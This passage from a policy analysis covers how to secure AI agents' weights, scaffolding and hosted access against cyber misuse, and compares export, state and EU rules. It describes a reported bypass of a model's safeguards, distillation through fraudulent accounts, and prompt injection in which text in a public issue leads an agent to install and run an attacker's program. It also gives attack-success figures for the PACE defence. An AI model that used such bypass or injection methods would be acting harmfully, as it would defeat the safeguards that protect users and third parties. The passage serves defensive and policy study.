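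OpenAI restricted the next version, GPT-6 Cyber, in a similar way, releasing it first to a small number of approved customers (Shao, 2026, *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*). According to OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*, the company trained the model to stay within the scope that researchers set. This training should help when an agent strays from its task, but it protects less against a customer who lies about which systems they are allowed to attack.

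### One model under two sets of rules

Anthropic offers the same model under two names, Fable and Mythos. Fable has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, so anyone can use it (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Organisations that want Mythos must apply through a verification programme for security or life-sciences work.

When the safeguards flag a request to Fable 5.2, a weaker model usually answers instead. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* names Opus 4.8 as the substitute for cybersecurity requests and Opus 5 for biology requests. A customer who asks for an exploit therefore gets, at most, help from an older model with its own safeguards.

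Smaller AI systems called classifiers do the flagging by checking requests and replies. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company sets them to block many requests that are probably harmless as a safety margin, so that someone who gets slightly past them still reaches nothing dangerous. This inconveniences honest customers. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that under 5% of sessions triggered Fable 5's safeguards on average, but the share is probably much higher for people who work on security all day.

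A thief who copied the weights behind Fable would also have the model behind Mythos, and could use it without classifiers or an application for access. Offering such a capable model to the public this way therefore depends on keeping its weights secret.

### Limits on tools and volume

A provider can withhold its own hosted tools, such as web search, but it can't withhold programs on a customer's computer, such as the network scanners used in the espionage campaign. Safeguards therefore can't depend on customers keeping the scaffolding that a provider supplies.

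Limits on usage volume do little against a single attack, since a long run can cost less than $100. They could do more against distillation, in which a company sends a hosted model a very large number of prompts and trains its own model to imitate the answers. The company never obtains the original weights, and its model learns mainly the skills the prompts covered. But the company can run or publish the new model without the original provider's safeguards.

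In February 2026, Anthropic reported that three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Each account averaged fewer than 700 exchanges. A busy coding agent can make that many calls in a few days, so a usage limit low enough to stop the average fraudulent account would also stop many honest programmers. Two more promising defenses are looking for groups of accounts that behave alike and making false identities harder to create.

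The number of exchanges doesn't show how much the three companies' models improved. But all three publish model weights, so successful distillation could shorten the lag between private and open-weight models. Poor control over accounts would then reduce the value of keeping the original weights secret, even if nobody broke into the servers that hold them.

### Monitoring and withdrawal

Some misuse is visible only across many requests. One request to scan a network may come from its owner, but requests to scan the networks of 30 unrelated companies probably don't. Anthropic's *Covered Models* says the company therefore keeps prompts and replies from Fable and Mythos for at least 30 days by default and uses automated systems to review them. In the 2025 espionage campaign, sustained activity eventually led to detection.

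Keeping this data is a problem for customers with strict privacy obligations. Anthropic temporarily lets eligible companies use Fable without this retention, though the classifiers still check each request. It is also introducing a system that stores the monitoring data in the customer's own cloud. Until a company adopts that system, an intruder who took over its account could be harder to spot.

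A provider that detects misuse can cut off the customer's access immediately. OpenAI's contract lets it suspend a customer at its own discretion, without a refund. But suspension works only as well as the identity checks that stop the same customer from opening another account.

### The June 2026 restrictions

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small group of partners. Three days later, the US government used export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners, to order an end to access by any foreign national. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* notes that the order covered its own foreign employees and took effect immediately. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it had to withdraw both models from all users.

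The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They had used the model to identify several software flaws and to produce code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic tested other models and found that several, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. Every model it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the exploit demonstration.

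Anthropic is arguing that the bypass gives attackers no uplift, since they could do no more with it than with the fallback. This is a convincing reply to that one report, although Anthropic had a clear commercial interest in making it. It is less relevant to the risk of a broader bypass, which Anthropic thinks somebody will probably find eventually. The government gave no details of its concern in its letter, so it is unclear whether the Amazon report was the only reason for the order.

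OpenAI faced a milder restriction. In late June, the administration asked it to release GPT-5.6 only as a limited preview, according to Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks*. By 10 August, GPT-5.6 Sol was in production with safeguards that screened hacking requests.

On 26 June, the government approved access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations. It lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also raised more false alarms in ordinary programming. Anthropic also promised government testers earlier access to future models and their safeguards.

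For more than two weeks, the order kept Fable 5 from defenders as well as attackers. Phil Venables, a former security chief at Google Cloud, told Axios that most companies could start looking for flaws with older, cheaper models. But Anthropic might have kept access open for many customers if it had already verified their nationalities. If the model's weights had been open, the government could not have shut off access at all.

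The episode also showed that there is no common way to judge how serious a bypass is. Anthropic is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score a bypass on how far it takes someone beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to use and how easy it is to discover. The first criterion is close to the definition of uplift.

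### Hostile text and altered tools

An honest customer's agent can also do harm if somebody else misdirects it. Besides the agent's permission rules, scaffolding often holds passwords or access tokens for email, code and databases. An attacker who alters a tool or plants text that the agent will read can use that access without seeing the passwords.

Marketplaces for agent skills try to prevent this by scanning each skill before publishing it. *Detecting Insecure Compositions of Clean Agent Skills via Capability-Flow Graph Analysis* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2026) shows why that isn't enough. The researchers analysed 13,598 skills that had passed the security review of ClawHub, a large marketplace, to find combinations in which one skill reads outside text and the agent passes that text to another skill that can do something dangerous.

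In one pair, the first skill reads issues (public comments about a software project), and the second installs and runs projects. Each is harmless alone, but with both installed, instructions in an issue could lead the agent to run an attacker's program on the user's machine. The attacker doesn't have to change either skill or the agent's software.

Li, Fu and colleagues found 612 such combinations and tested them on three agent frameworks with three models each. On average, 79.2% of the attacks worked. Fewer than half of the successful attacks worked in all three frameworks, and fewer than half worked with all three models, so the scaffolding and the model both affect how vulnerable an agent is.

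The simplest remedy is least privilege, which means giving an agent only the permissions its current task requires. An agent that summarises issues needs to read them, but it doesn't need to install software. Without permission to install software during that task, a hostile instruction can't make the agent install anything. The drawbacks are that this limits the agent's ability to combine many tools, which is largely why people use agents, and that somebody has to decide which tools each task needs.

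Isolation limits the damage when an agent goes wrong. OpenAI advises Daybreak customers to run security work in a controlled environment, with no access to sensitive production systems or the open internet, and to test its boundaries regularly. An agent that has to send email or update a live database can't be fully isolated, so its actions also need to be checked in advance. In Codex, OpenAI encourages Daybreak customers to use a mode that reviews any action needing extra permissions before it runs.

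### Checks at the moment of action

*PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains why some checks have to wait until an agent is about to act. Suppose a skill sends email, and its written instructions tell the model how to compose the message. One version uses a fixed template, while another has the model copy a password into the text. The code is identical in both, so a reviewer who examines only the code can't tell them apart, and the only safe policy is to keep checking what both versions do. Just before the email goes out, software can compare the actual message and recipient with what the user asked for.

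PACE makes two checks before every tool call. The effect check converts the user's authenticated request into permissions for particular actions, resources and amounts, then compares them with what the call would do. Permissions come only from that request, so text on a web page can't add new ones. The path check traces where the data in the call came from. If untrusted or secret data could reach a risky action, it tries to break the connection, usually by blocking the call.

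Li, Wang and colleagues tested PACE on eight benchmarks with three models. Across 79 comparisons with the undefended agent and other published defences, PACE had the lowest rate of successful attacks in 62 and tied for the lowest in 14. The table shows results for GPT-5.6 Luna on five of the benchmarks, using whichever type of attack worked best in each case. The usefulness scores are each benchmark's own measure of how well the agent does its job.

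| Benchmark | Attacks succeeding, no defence | Attacks succeeding, PACE | Usefulness, no defence | Usefulness, PACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 100.0% | 8.1% | 73.8 | 72.1 |
| MSB | 98.8% | 3.8% | 89.1 | 94.9 |
| InjecAgent (enhanced) | 50.5% | 30.8% | Not measured | Not measured |
| AgentDyn | 19.5% | 0.0% | 74.8 | 73.6 |
| WASP | 4.8% | 0.0% | 86.9 | 95.2 |

PACE blocked most attacks and reduced usefulness by at most 3 points on any full benchmark. On InjecAgent, however, nearly a third of the attacks still succeeded.

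Fixed attacks can make a defence look stronger than it is, because real attackers adapt. Li, Wang and colleagues therefore ran a smaller test in which a search program revised its attack after each failure. It succeeded against 21 of 30 targets without a defence and none of the 30 with PACE. With so few targets, the true success rate against PACE could still be as high as about 11%, and the program had only 50 attempts at each target.

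They also tested the checks separately, using Qwen3.8-27B on a smaller set of cases:

| Checks in use | AgentDojo attacks succeeding | AgentDojo usefulness | AgentDyn attacks succeeding | AgentDyn usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.4% | 76.8 | 25.0% | 66.7 |
| Path check | 0.0% | 13.6 | 0.0% | 0.0 |
| Effect check | 0.0% | 64.6 | 1.7% | 36.7 |
| Full PACE | 0.0% | 67.2 | 0.0% | 33.3 |

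The path check stopped every attack on these two benchmarks, but mostly by stopping the agent from doing anything useful. The effect check protected the agent nearly as well and left it much more useful. Full PACE combines both checks with a component that reduces needless refusals, but it still halved the agent's usefulness on AgentDyn, a much larger drop than the 3-point loss on the full benchmarks. A company would therefore have to measure the loss of usefulness on its own tasks.

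PACE also has a mathematical guarantee, but it applies only to a stricter version than the one Li, Wang and colleagues tested. The stricter version never lets a call through unless the dangerous path stays cut, while the tested version can restore a call that the path check blocked, provided the effect check approves it. Neither version can reliably recognise a secret that the model has paraphrased or translated, or detect a hidden action inside a tool.

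PACE also relies on someone correctly describing in advance what each tool can do. An attacker who could edit these descriptions, or the software that enforces them, could turn the protection off, so the operator has to store both where neither the agent nor an outside supplier can change them.

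## Deciding which artifacts the law should control

Most of the protections described so far are voluntary, and companies can drop them. A government that wants to require protection has to name a controlled artifact, meaning a file, program, service or body of knowledge whose transfer or use the law restricts. For AI agents, it could name the weights file, the scaffolding program, the service that runs a hosted model, or any complete system that a test shows to have dangerous capabilities.

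A useful rule needs a definition that companies can apply, a way to detect violations and a way to stop them. It should cover what attackers use without making ordinary security work illegal. None of the four options meets all these requirements alone. The best combination is probably to use capability tests to decide which models need control, then regulate access to those models and the security of their unreleased weights. Controls on programs make sense only for tools built for attack.

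### Weights and export classification 4E091

The US government tried to control weights in January 2025. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which regulates exports of technology with military uses, created a classification, 4E091, that would require companies to get a licence before sending the weights of the most advanced closed models abroad. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) explains why it chose weights. A model's architecture and supporting code are often public, or easier to reverse-engineer than new weights are to train. Thieves can also copy stolen weights and send them anywhere immediately.

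The classification covered closed-weight models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. The law firm Perkins Coie estimates in *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* that this was about twice the computing used to train the most advanced models of the time, so the rule covered no existing model. BIS would normally refuse a licence if the recipient was headquartered outside a group of 19 countries, consisting of the US and close partners. Companies from those countries could receive weights without a licence if they stored them securely and outside places such as China and Russia.

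A computing threshold is easy to apply because developers know roughly how much computing they have used, but it is a poor measure of danger. Two models trained with the same amount of computing can differ greatly in hacking skill, and distillation can give a model some of a stronger model's abilities with far less computing.

The rule did not control open weights. It also exempted any closed model whose training used less computing than a developer would need to match the best open-weight model. The threshold could therefore rise over time:

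threshold = the larger of 10²⁶ operations and the computing needed to match the best open-weight model

If training a model to match the best open-weight model took 3 × 10²⁶ operations, a company could export a closed model trained with 2 × 10²⁶. The law allows this because anyone denied the closed model could use the open one instead.

A closed model built on an open one was controlled only if the extra training exceeded 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations or 25% of the total, whichever was higher. For a model with a total of 3 × 10²⁶ operations, the limit on extra training would be 7.5 × 10²⁵, three quarters of the threshold for an ordinary closed model. That leaves a lot of room to specialise an open model for attack, given that Wei and colleagues' attacker spent only a few hours on one chip.

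The storage conditions were stricter than the classification. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an unofficial copy of the text, includes a requirement to keep weights on devices that no other organisation used and to limit how fast data could leave through every interface. If somebody could extract the weights through an interface within six months, the company had to restrict that interface to a narrow set of functions. For the 1.1-terabyte version of Ergo, that condition would apply to any connection faster than about 0.56 megabits per second. The conditions also classed "proprietary techniques used for advanced AI training" as highly confidential, but didn't mention scaffolding.

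Detecting an illegal export would have been harder than defining one. Weights can cross a border through an encrypted connection, and BIS would have depended largely on companies' own records to detect the transfer. After a theft, the government could prosecute people it caught, but it couldn't retrieve the copies.

BIS never tested any of this, because in May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Commerce Department told its staff not to enforce the rule and announced that it would rescind it. The rule remained legally in force for another 18 months, as GAO, Congress's audit office, confirmed in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026). BIS formally rescinded it on 19 November 2026, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that this removed classification 4E091. The US export control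 list now has no entry specifically for model weights, though the government can still issue orders about particular models, as it did with Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026.

The current administration has also treated open weights leniently. An executive order of 3 June 2026 set up voluntary government reviews of advanced models before release. In August, Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that open-weight models were exempt but that officials were considering including them. The government has not published the final framework, but it still seems to leave them out, according to Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free*.

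Restricting open weights would burden many people who have nothing to do with attacks. An August letter on Microsoft's website (2026) argues that open weights give Americans more control over the technology they rely on and make advanced AI more widely available. Microsoft has a commercial interest in this position because it rents out computers that run open-weight models. A government that wanted to control open weights would have to act before the developer released them.

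### Programs and "intrusion software"

Governments already control the export of hacking programs, and the history of those controls shows how difficult such programs are to define. The Wassenaar Arrangement is an agreement among about 40 countries to coordinate export controls on weapons and dual-use technology. In 2013 its members added controls aimed at companies that sold spying tools to repressive governments.

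The controls rest on a definition of "intrusion software", which must be specially designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools or to defeat a device's protections. It must also either extract or change data, or alter a program's normal path so that it runs external instructions. The control list covers systems and programs specially designed to generate, command or deliver intrusion software, as well as technology for developing it, but not the intrusion software itself. Members wanted the controls to cover the platform an operator uses to infect and control phones, without making every infected phone a controlled export.

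Security researchers objected that this still covered much of their work. A report of a new flaw often includes a working exploit, and explaining how the exploit works could count as transferring technology for developing intrusion software. Researchers in different countries might have needed licences to discuss a flaw with each other or with the company that had to fix it. Companies might also have needed licences to share test tools with their own foreign offices.

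BIS proposed a broad American version in 2015. Industry and Congress resisted, and BIS went back to the other Wassenaar members to renegotiate. According to the law firm Miller & Chevalier, in 2017 the members agreed to describe the controlled programs more precisely and to exclude both technology exchanged to disclose vulnerabilities or respond to attacks and products limited to basic software updates.

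BIS adopted the revised controls in October 2021 and issued a final version in May 2022. Its stated reason was that such items can help people spy on networks or disrupt them (Arnold & Porter, 2022). BIS also created a licence exception, Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE), which lets companies make many of these exports without applying for a licence. The eCFR, the official online edition of federal regulations, lists the items ACE covers.

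ACE generally doesn't cover exports to private customers in countries such as China and Russia, except for vulnerability disclosure or incident response, or to certain favoured customers. Exporters also can't use it if they know, or have reason to know, that the customer will attack a system without its owner's permission.

Lawyers disagree about how much ACE helps. Akin Gump's *U.S. Department of Commerce Implements New Export Controls* describes it as a complex set of rules meant to allow most products to reach most users. DLA Piper's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2021) says it depends so much on the facts of each case that it helps with only a narrow set of exports. Both could be right, because a rule can permit most sales and still require a lawyer to check each one.

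#### Whether agent scaffolding counts

These controls could cover an offensive agent's scaffolding, depending on what it does. A harness that turns flaws into exploits, sends them to targets and controls the compromised machines looks much like a system for generating, delivering and commanding intrusion software. AISLE's simple scanner does not look like one because it only reads code and reports flaws.

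The division between model and scaffolding makes it harder to decide which artifacts the law should control. If the model writes the exploit, the seller of the scaffolding could argue that the scaffolding only passes messages. That argument is weaker for modules that deliver the exploit or manage the compromised machines. An instruction file might count as technology instead of software if it explains in detail how to develop intrusion software, but general advice to plan carefully and check results would not.

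General harnesses such as Codex and mini-SWE-agent almost certainly fall outside the controls, because they were not specially designed for intrusion. American export rules also generally don't apply to software published for anyone to download. That exempts ARTEMIS and Cochise, even if a private program with the same functions would need a licence.

The controls therefore apply mainly to private, specialised attack systems that a company in a member country wants to sell or send abroad. This target is sensible but narrow. The group behind the 2025 espionage campaign wrote its own framework, and Anthropic links the group to China, which isn't a member of Wassenaar.

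### Services and rented computing

A rule about services would apply to companies that run models for others. These companies are easier to find than people who copy files, and they can see requests and close accounts. A law could require them to do what some already do voluntarily, such as checking identities, keeping records for a limited time and suspending customers who attack others.

The 2025 rule restricted where companies could store weights but deliberately placed no new limits on access through an application programming interface (API), the connection that outside software uses to reach a hosted model. BIS wanted people abroad to keep using American models without receiving the weights. This approach makes sense if providers can distinguish honest customers from attackers, but the rule didn't require them to try.

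The 2025 rule did cover rented computing. It included a warning to cloud companies that helping certain foreign customers train a controlled model could lead to an illegal export of its weights. According to the National Law Review, rescinding the rule seemed to reopen this gap, since Chinese companies could rent advanced chips abroad that they weren't allowed to buy.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (November 2026) closes part of the gap in controls on remote access. Under the rule, an exporter needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if it knows the data centre will provide a large amount of computing to companies from China or other countries under a US arms embargo. Data centres that start doing so later also need a licence. Commercial recommender systems, which suggest products or posts, are exempt.

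Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of chip speed. Perkins Coie equates 790 million units with roughly 50,000 high-end chips, so 12 million units is about 760 chips. That threshold suits a rule meant to stop companies from training or running advanced models on a large scale. It would seldom apply to a group that needs only a few chips to attack a network.

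Service rules miss anyone who runs open or stolen weights on their own hardware. They also burden honest customers, who have to prove their identity and let someone else store their prompts. A badly prepared rule can shut out every customer, as the June 2026 order to Anthropic did.

### Capability tests in state, European and federal rules

The last option is to control any system that passes a test, such as completing a simulated network attack, regardless of its components. This option most directly targets the harm a government wants to prevent, and it could cover an ordinary model that becomes dangerous with good scaffolding.

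A capability test is also hard to define, because the result depends heavily on the scaffolding, tools and token budget. A rule would have to specify all three and be updated as agents improve. If the rule covered every complete system, a programmer who added memory to an agent might create a new controlled artifact without knowing it. Requiring developers to test their models in strong scaffolding before release is more practical.

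Existing rules do this unevenly:

| Rule | Protection of weights | Scaffolding and tools in tests |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Large developers must publish how they secure unreleased weights | No specific requirement |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | Similar to California's | No specific requirement |
| EU Code of Practice, safety and security chapter | Signatories commit to specific measures | Required where needed to bring out the model's abilities |

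SB 53, which California passed in September 2025, defines a frontier model by the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations as the rescinded export rule. Companies that develop such models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework explaining how they test for catastrophic risks and how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer. The law doesn't set a minimum level of security, so a company can comply with weak protection if it describes that protection honestly.

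Under SB 53's reporting rule, theft of weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. A developer might therefore never have to report a quiet theft under that provision, although the state could learn most from hearing about it early. SB 53 also lets developers decide how to test their models, so a developer could run a model in poor scaffolding and report a reassuring result without breaking any specific testing rule.

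The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 had a stronger testing requirement. Developers would have had to describe how they would test whether a model could become more dangerous if somebody modified it, gave it more computing power or combined it with other software. That last phrase covers scaffolding without naming it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to amend it along the lines of California's law. The amended act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

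The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI is the clearest of the three on both questions. Companies sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's binding AI Act. Its safety and security chapter applies to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model that took more than 10²⁵ operations to train. Signatories commit to encrypting stored weights, restricting access to them, and defending against insiders as well as outside criminals.

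The chapter lifts these security commitments for a model less capable than one anyone can already download. Like the 2025 export rule, it compares the model with what an attacker could use instead.

The chapter requires evaluators to bring out a model's full abilities, for instance by adapting its scaffolding, tools and computing budget. They have to match the effort a realistic attacker could manage, and their tests should reflect how people will use the model. This standard is right in principle, but evaluators have to judge what a realistic attacker can do, and scaffolding can improve within weeks of a test.

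*The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), from the AI policy publication Transformer, reviews three proposals in the US Congress that would go further. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations and let the government block the release of dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, and none had become law by 4 December 2026.

Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies, though most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

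A regulator that can block a release needs better tests than one that only reads reports. If it tested a model in a bare loop with a small token budget, it could approve one that customers would make dangerous within days. Evaluators inside a company could in principle test the model in the developer's own scaffolding, which outsiders often can't obtain.

The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. With liability, lawmakers don't have to decide beforehand whether the weights or the scaffolding will cause the harm. But liability does little about people who deliberately use agents to commit crimes.

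### Three cases

The four options give very different results when applied to particular situations:

| Rule names | Public weights, private attack scaffolding | Leaked general coding harness | Foreign user of a hosted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | No effect | No effect | No effect, since the weights don't move |
| Program | Can restrict sale or export of the scaffolding | Little effect, large burden | Little effect |
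| Service | Works only if the attacker rents computing | Can restrict the hosted models it calls | Can check, monitor and cut off the user |
| Tested system | Can reveal the danger if someone submits the system | Nothing to test without a model | Can identify which models need stricter access |

Suppose a company combines a freely available model with private scaffolding for breaking into networks. The scaffolding could contribute much of the danger, as it did in Fan and colleagues' penetration-testing scenarios. A program control like Wassenaar's is the only one of the four that directly restricts the scaffolding, and it could stop the company from selling that scaffolding to a hostile government.

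Such a control would do much less against attackers who build their own scaffolding or have a model build it. A broader control would also catch companies that sell automated penetration tests to defenders, so the law should depend on what the program is for and who buys it, with exceptions like those in ACE. A capability test could help officials judge a licence application, but criminals won't submit their systems for testing.

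The case for controlling a leaked general harness, such as Claude Code's source, is very weak. The program has no hacking ability without a model, it was not specially designed for intrusion, and free alternatives perform about as well on software repair. A law broad enough to cover it would also cover dozens of other coding tools and perhaps a 90-line teaching example. Providers of hosted models can still decide who uses their models through the leaked program.

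By contrast, when a foreign user rents a hosted model, the weights stay on the provider's servers and the user may bring their own scaffolding, so rules about transferring either one don't apply. A rule covering the service can require the provider to verify the customer, watch for attacks and cut off access. Nationality alone is a crude test, because it excludes foreign defenders and misses an attacker with a stolen American account. A better rule would require stronger checks for more capable models, and for customers who want them without the usual safeguards.

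A customer whom the provider rejects can still rent chips and run an open-weight model. A model like Ergo needs about 17 chips. The November rule would probably not apply to a data centre that rented out that many, even to a Chinese company, unless its other customers from embargoed countries brought the total above the equivalent of about 760 chips.

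## Dividing a security budget between weights, scaffolding and access

Even where the law requires some protection, an organisation has to decide how to spend its security budget. It can compare possible measures using a rough calculation based on the chance of losing each component, the uplift an attacker would gain from it and how long that advantage would last.

### From a list of components to a number

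The calculation takes six steps:

1. List what an attacker could take or use, including each set of weights, each private piece of scaffolding and each kind of account or password.
2. Name the attacker. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* does this with scenarios that specify an attacker's resources, target and method. One has a modestly funded group steal a company's data with purchased passwords.
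3. Find that attacker's fallback for the component.
4. Estimate the uplift over the fallback.
5. Estimate how many months the advantage would last before the attacker could get something equally good, or before the defender cut off access.
6. Estimate how far the proposed measure lowers the chance of loss.

The last three estimates give the benefit of the measure:

benefit = fall in probability of loss × uplift × months of advantage

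Uplift here means extra successes per 100 attempts. The formula assumes that the attacker makes the same number of attempts each month and that every extra success does equal harm. The result is useful only for comparing measures.

### A worked example

All the figures in this example are illustrative. A developer can buy either a measure that lowers the chance of losing its weights by 10 percentage points or one that lowers the chance of losing its private scaffolding by 20. In the earlier 10/20/40/70 grid, the new model adds 50 points for an attacker who already has the good scaffolding, and the good scaffolding adds 30 for an attacker who already has the new model. An equally good open-weight model is six months away, and an outsider could rebuild the scaffolding in half a month.

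| Case | Benefit of securing weights | Benefit of securing scaffolding |
|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.10 × 50 × 6 = 30 | 0.20 × 30 × 0.5 = 3 |
| Open-weight rival arrives in one month | 0.10 × 50 × 1 = 5 | 3 |
| Scaffolding takes six months to rebuild | 30 | 0.20 × 30 × 6 = 36 |
| Both changes | 5 | 36 |

The ranking reverses because the two measures are worth almost the same per month of a thief's advantage, 5 for securing the weights (0.10 × 50) and 6 for securing the scaffolding (0.20 × 30). The weights lead in the starting case only because the advantage from stealing them lasts twelve times as long. With these figures, securing the scaffolding is better whenever the advantage from stealing it lasts more than five-sixths as long as the advantage from stealing the weights. The early rival alone doesn't reverse the ranking if the scaffolding still takes only two weeks to rebuild.

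Access controls fit the same formula, but some shorten the attacker's advantage instead of preventing it. Suppose an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a usable account, gains 20 successes per 100 attempts from it and keeps it for a month. The expected advantage is 0.60 × 20 × 1 = 12. Identity checks that halve the chance of getting an account reduce this to 6. Monitoring alone, if it closes the account after a quarter of a month, reduces it to 3. Using both reduces it to 1.5, a benefit of 10.5, which is less than the 15 you'd get by adding their separate benefits of 6 and 9.

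The benefit of securing the weights also depends on access. If stolen weights would give an attacker only 10 points more than an account already does, that benefit falls from 30 to 6 in the starting case. Better account checks would remove that fallback and make the weights more valuable to steal, so the developer should recalculate after each purchase.

### What each measure costs

Dividing each measure's benefit by its cost can change the order again. If the weight measure costs $20 million and the scaffolding measure $1 million, the starting case gives 1.5 units of benefit per million dollars for the weights and 3 for the scaffolding. The developer can buy both with $21 million, but if it has only $20 million, it should buy the weight measure, because buying the scaffolding measure first would leave too little for the weight measure, which has ten times the benefit. Ranking by benefit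 per dollar works best when the measures cost little compared with the budget.

The purchase price of security measures leaves out a large part of their cost. Brundage, in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, argues that security in AI companies is expensive mainly because it slows research and product releases. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted disagreed about whether the strictest measures were worthwhile, but they generally did not dispute that the measures were costly or that the security need was real. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect protecting know-how to reduce productivity more than protecting weights, because it means restricting conversations and documents that people use every day.

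To decide how large the whole budget should be, an organisation needs an estimate of harm in money. University of Maryland's *Smith Researchers Produce New Framework for Smarter Cybersecurity Budgeting* (2026) applies a well-known model by Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb, which multiplies the probability of a successful attack by the loss it would cause. *Investing in Cybersecurity* explains that the best level of spending is the point where another dollar prevents only a dollar of expected loss. For two broad classes of relationship between spending and the chance of a breach, that point has an upper limit:

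maximum spending = probability of a breach × loss ÷ e ≈ 37% of the expected loss

A developer with a 10% chance of a theft that would cost it $1 billion has an expected loss of $100 million. It should spend at most about $37 million, or 1/e of that loss, on preventing the theft, and the best amount could be much lower.

This limit is too low if the developer counts only its own losses, because much of the harm from stolen weights would fall on the people attacked with them. The calculation also assumes a fixed probability of attack, although a government might respond to better defences by trying harder.

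The model also implies that the asset most likely to be breached doesn't always deserve the most money (University of Maryland, 2007). A harness that runs on customers' computers is extremely exposed, but no affordable measure makes its code much less likely to leak, so spending money to keep it secret achieves almost nothing.

### Whether scaffolding deserves as much protection as weights

Gundlach and colleagues found that scaffolds explained more of the variation in price and performance than models did. If scaffolding contributes that much, a thief who copies it may gain a lot of capability, yet scaffold security gets much less attention than weight security. They suggest that securing scaffolding is "perhaps just as important" as securing models.

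The harm from a theft depends partly on how closely the scaffolding fits a particular model. If a developer trains its model inside its own harness and adjusts the harness to the model's strengths, a thief would need both to get full performance, so losing either one alone would be less serious. Companies could strengthen this effect by making the scaffolding depend on tools that only AI labs or other legitimate organisations can use. Scaffolding that works well with any model is more dangerous to lose, because it could improve many models with little adaptation.

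Whether their conclusion holds depends on what the thief already has. In the worked example, the scaffolding's uplift of 30 assumes that the thief can already run the new model, and the weights' uplift of 50 assumes that the thief already has the good scaffolding. A thief with only the old model and plain scaffolding would gain 30 points from the weights and 10 from the scaffolding. If both advantages last six months, the benefits become:

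- weights: 0.10 × 30 × 6 = 18
- scaffolding: 0.20 × 10 × 6 = 12

The scaffolding measure is therefore better when the thief already has the other component (36 versus 30) and worse when the thief has neither (12 versus 18). Close tailoring widens the difference between these two cases.

Many attackers can already use a suitable model through an account or a download. As open-weight models improve, more attackers will have one, which strengthens the case for protecting scaffolding. Weaker models may also benefit more from scaffolding. *RoadmapBench* (2026), a test of long software upgrades, found that switching between two harnesses moved Claude Opus 4.6's score by only 0.9 points, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro gained 7.9 points from OpenHands. GLM-5.1 and Qwen3.6-Plus did worse in OpenHands, though, so thieves can't assume that a stolen harness will suit their model. Starace gives a similar warning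 about moving scaffolding between model families.

Other evidence suggests a smaller gain. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) ran three open-weight models in three harnesses on 642 software tasks. The choice of harness explained 0.3% of the variance in whether a run succeeded, compared with 2.7% for the choice of model. The harness mainly affected cost. For example, Kimi K3 used twice as many tokens per solved task in mini-SWE-agent as in Pi. One model, Inkling, was an exception and scored 5.8 to 7.5 points lower in Pi than in the other two harnesses. Anyone can download all three harnesses, so the study doesn't measure what a private one would add.

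The value of stolen scaffolding depends on which model the thief has and what other scaffolding the thief could use. With Claude Opus 4.5, the free mini-SWE-agent came within a point of the much larger OpenHands on software repair, according to figures in *From Question Answering to Task Completion*. Gundlach and colleagues' warning is therefore convincing for specialised private scaffolding that works with models attackers already have, but much weaker for general harnesses, which have good free substitutes.

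### A frontier developer

A developer of leading models should usually give its newest weights the most protection. The most capable thief is a government that can write its own scaffolding and buy the chips but lacks the model. Given the cyber lag Barry measured, stealing the weights on release day would give that government a six- or seven-month advantage.

Claude Mythos Preview is one example of how long such an advantage lasts. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that an open-weight model with similarly strong exploit-building skills arrived about five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. During the restricted release, Anthropic's partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. A theft would have reduced this head start.

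By September, attackers had much less reason to steal that model because they could use GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, instead. In simulated tests, Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time using simple techniques. They work at Anthropic, which competes with GLM's developer, but the American government's testing centre, CAISI, also judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyberattacks at the time.

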